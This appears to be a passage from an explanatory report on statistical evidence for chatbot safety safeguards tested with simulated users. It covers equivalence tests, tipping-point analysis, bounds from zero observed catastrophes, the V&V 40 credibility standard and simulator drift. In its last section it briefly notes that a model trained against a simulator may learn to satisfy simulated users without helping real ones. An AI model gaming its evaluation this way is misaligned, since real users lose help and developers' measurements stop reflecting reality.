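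The method needs a lot of data. Schultzberg simulated a rule for releasing changes without a real test. The rule was supposed to keep the share of released changes with no benefit below 5%, but when it was based on 100 past changes, that share exceeded 5% in a fifth of the simulated histories. Mixing different kinds of change can also mislead. He constructed two groups of changes in which the evaluation predicted nothing within either group but appeared to explain 81% of the variation when the groups were combined. This can happen if, for example, new models improve both simulated and real results while changes of wording improve neither.

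Few developers have tested even ten safeguards on real people in distress. With so few, comparing simulated results with real ones can show that a simulator is bad but not that it is good. Random guessing would correctly predict the direction of the effect for all five safeguards in a set of five about 3% of the time. If nearly every safeguard helps, a simulator that always predicts a benefit will also do well, so the set should include some that didn't help.

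### Showing that a safeguard has no important cost

A safeguard may protect people in distress but make a chatbot less helpful to everyone else. If a developer compares the chatbot with and without the safeguard and finds no significant difference in helpfulness, the safeguard may still have reduced it. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a small study can miss a real difference. He found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a nonsignificant result.

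An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof:

1. Before seeing the data, choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
2. Measure the difference and calculate its 90% confidence interval.
3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% error rate. Suppose a developer would accept a change of up to 2 percentage points in the share of ordinary requests the chatbot handles successfully.

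| Users in each group | Success without safeguard | Success with safeguard | Difference (90% interval) | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 75% | −5 points (−14.7 to +4.7) | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 80% | 79.2% | −0.8 points (−1.7 to +0.1) | Yes |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but only the larger study supports the claim. The smaller study's result is compatible with a loss of 14 points. If the safeguard had no effect, the developer would need about 6,850 users in each group for an 80% chance of supporting the claim. A developer who worries only about a loss can test one end of the margin, which requires about 4,950 users in each group. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this a non-inferiority claim.

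With simulated users, the margin must also cover the simulator's error. If simulated and real effects have differed by up to 3 points for past safeguards, a simulated loss of 0.5 points could be a real loss of 3.5, which is outside a 2-point margin.

The margin should depend on the decision. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined how safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, software that organizes its work into steps. It used a margin of 2 points, the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision, and found equivalence in 4 of 12 comparisons. One scaffold's overall effect was statistically significant but within the margin. Two points would be far too wide for a harm that affects 3% of users, because the rate could rise to almost 5% and still count as equivalent.

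Equivalence tests can also make a simulator look better than it is. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 effects from survey experiments. The predictions matched the human effects within a fifth of a standard deviation in 58 cases, but a forecast of no effect would also have passed in 42 of these. The other 16 are better evidence. They came from the 84 cases where a forecast of no effect would have failed, and a simulator that didn't respond to the interventions would be expected to pass in only about 1.6 of those.

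Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in two experiments that told people how many others shared their views on climate change. The model passed three of four equivalence tests on what people intended to do, but a forecast of no effect would have passed all four. The simulated participants' beliefs about what others think shifted less than a fifth as much as real people's. A developer checking a simulator should therefore include some safeguards with large real effects.

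### How wrong would the baseline have to be?

When a developer can't measure the error in a baseline, it can still calculate how large an error would overturn its conclusion. In this method, called a tipping-point analysis, the developer lowers the baseline until the benefit disappears, then asks whether an error of that size is plausible.

The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers is robust in this sense, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. Waymo's cars were in 183 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, or 0.67 per million, compared with an estimated human rate of about 3.8. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the evidence of a benefit would disappear only if the human rate were below about 0.8, and even the uncorrected national rate is 1.2.

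The claim that a safeguard protects distressed users is much more fragile. Suppose 2% of real users with the safeguard come to harm and a simulation puts the baseline at 3%. The tipping point is 2%, so the benefit would disappear if the simulated baseline were too high by a factor of 1.5, the median error in OpenAI's forecasts. If the safeguard is worth having only when it prevents harm to at least 1 user in 200, an error of more than half a percentage point would be enough to make it not worth having. The developer should decide which errors are plausible before calculating the tipping point, because afterwards they may be tempted to call any inconvenient error unlikely.

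A grader's accuracy can also differ enough between two versions of a product to reverse the comparison. In an example from Schultzberg, the new version gives good replies 65% of the time, 2 points more often than the old one. The grader correctly marks 90% of the old version's good replies as good and 95% of both versions' bad replies as bad. If it marks only 87% of the new version's good replies as good, the 2-point improvement will look like a loss of 0.25 points. The tipping point is a drop of about 2.6 points from the 90% rate. To rule out a drop that large, people would have to check the grades for both versions, because checking the old version alone can't reveal it.

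### What zero catastrophes can show

Developers often have no failures to count when they claim that a catastrophe is unlikely. If a catastrophe has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After a million conversations without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be 3 in a million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week would have 300 catastrophes a week. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, and a developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million.

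Even this assumes that the conversations are independent, that they resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles to about 6/n. If a simulator produces its million conversations from 1,000 briefs and a failure depends mainly on the brief, the effective sample size is closer to 1,000 than to a million, and the bound is closer to 3 in 1,000.

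Finding an unfamiliar kind of failure is harder still. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies and assumed they would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They found no new kind, so they could rule out only rates above about 2.9 in 100,000, nearly seven times the 3/n bound.

Testing dangerous situations more heavily can reduce the number of tests a developer needs. Suppose the failure can occur only in conversations about making weapons, which are 1 in 1,000 of the total. If a developer tests 30,000 of these and finds no failure, the rate among them is below 1 in 10,000, so the overall rate is below 1 in 10 million. Reaching the same bound by sampling from all conversations would take 1,000 times as many tests. The bound holds only if the developer is right about where the failure can occur, and it doesn't cover attackers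 who keep trying until something works.

### More evidence for riskier decisions

Engineers who use computer models to test medical devices have a standard for deciding how much evidence a model needs. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, describe this standard, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 as V&V 40. Engineers first state the question they want to answer and the model's role in answering it. They then assess the model's risk, which combines two things:

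- model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence
- decision consequence, which is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong

The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence the model needs. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* considers one model of the metal plates that hold broken ribs together. In one use, the model replaces physical tests of a changed design. In another, engineers also run physical tests and rely mainly on those. The model has much more influence in the first use, so it needs better evidence there.

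FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) uses this approach for models based on physics or biological mechanisms. Pathmanathan (2024), presenting the guidance for the agency, said it excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models, so it applies to user simulators only by analogy. But the FDA asks drug companies to assess AI models by the same two factors, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What to Provide*.

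Applied to a chatbot, the approach might look like this.

| | Simulation is a small part of the evidence | Simulation is most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap to reverse | Choosing which wording to test on users next: check that the simulator follows its brief | Choosing a default tone: compare results with real users on a few tasks |
| Mistakes could cost lives | Starting a small, closely monitored release: check simulated effects against real ones for several safeguards | Releasing a safeguard to everyone without a real trial: check effects for many safeguards, among similar users, and within a margin set in advance |

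The standard separates validation from applicability, which reports on simulators often merge. Validation is whether the model matches reality where someone has checked, and applicability is how close those checks are to the intended use. Viceconti and colleagues state that validation is impossible without data to compare the model with. By that standard, clinicians' opinions of how realistic a simulated patient sounds don't validate the simulator, and neither does a good match with people asking for help with code.

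The approach's main weakness is that it sets no threshold for credibility. The FDA's guidance doesn't specify how much a submission needs, so companies propose a level and reviewers judge it. An AI developer usually has no such reviewer. The approach also requires the most evidence where real data are hardest to get, such as for suicidal users. A developer who can't supply that evidence can still reduce the simulation's influence, for example by making the first release smaller.

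### Why validation expires

A simulator that passed its checks last year may fail them now, partly because developers use it to improve their models. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a safeguard that all work equally well, and the simulator's errors vary between versions with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The version with the best simulated result will, on average, look about 1.9 points better than it is. Training a model directly against the simulator could exploit its errors even more, because the model may learn to satisfy simulated users instead of helping real ones. Past agreement between simulated and real effects came from safeguards that nobody had tuned against the simulator. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping a second simulator, or a group of real users, out of training.

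Users also change, and Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events and seasonal habits among the reasons old conversations could become unrepresentative. New tools are a bigger problem. A simulator checked against a chatbot that could only talk provides no evidence about what happens once the chatbot can send emails or spend money, because the old conversations contain no opportunities to misuse those abilities.

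A developer may not notice when an earlier check of a simulator against real users no longer holds. Schultzberg points out that once a company releases changes based on evaluations alone, it stops measuring their real effects. It would still test changes with less clear simulated results on real users, but those tests could look the same as before even if large improvements in simulation no longer helped real users. He suggests testing a random sample of the changes that pass in simulation on real users anyway. If a company releases 50 of these changes a year and tests one in ten, it will get about five new comparisons, enough to notice a simulator that has failed badly but not one that has become slightly worse.
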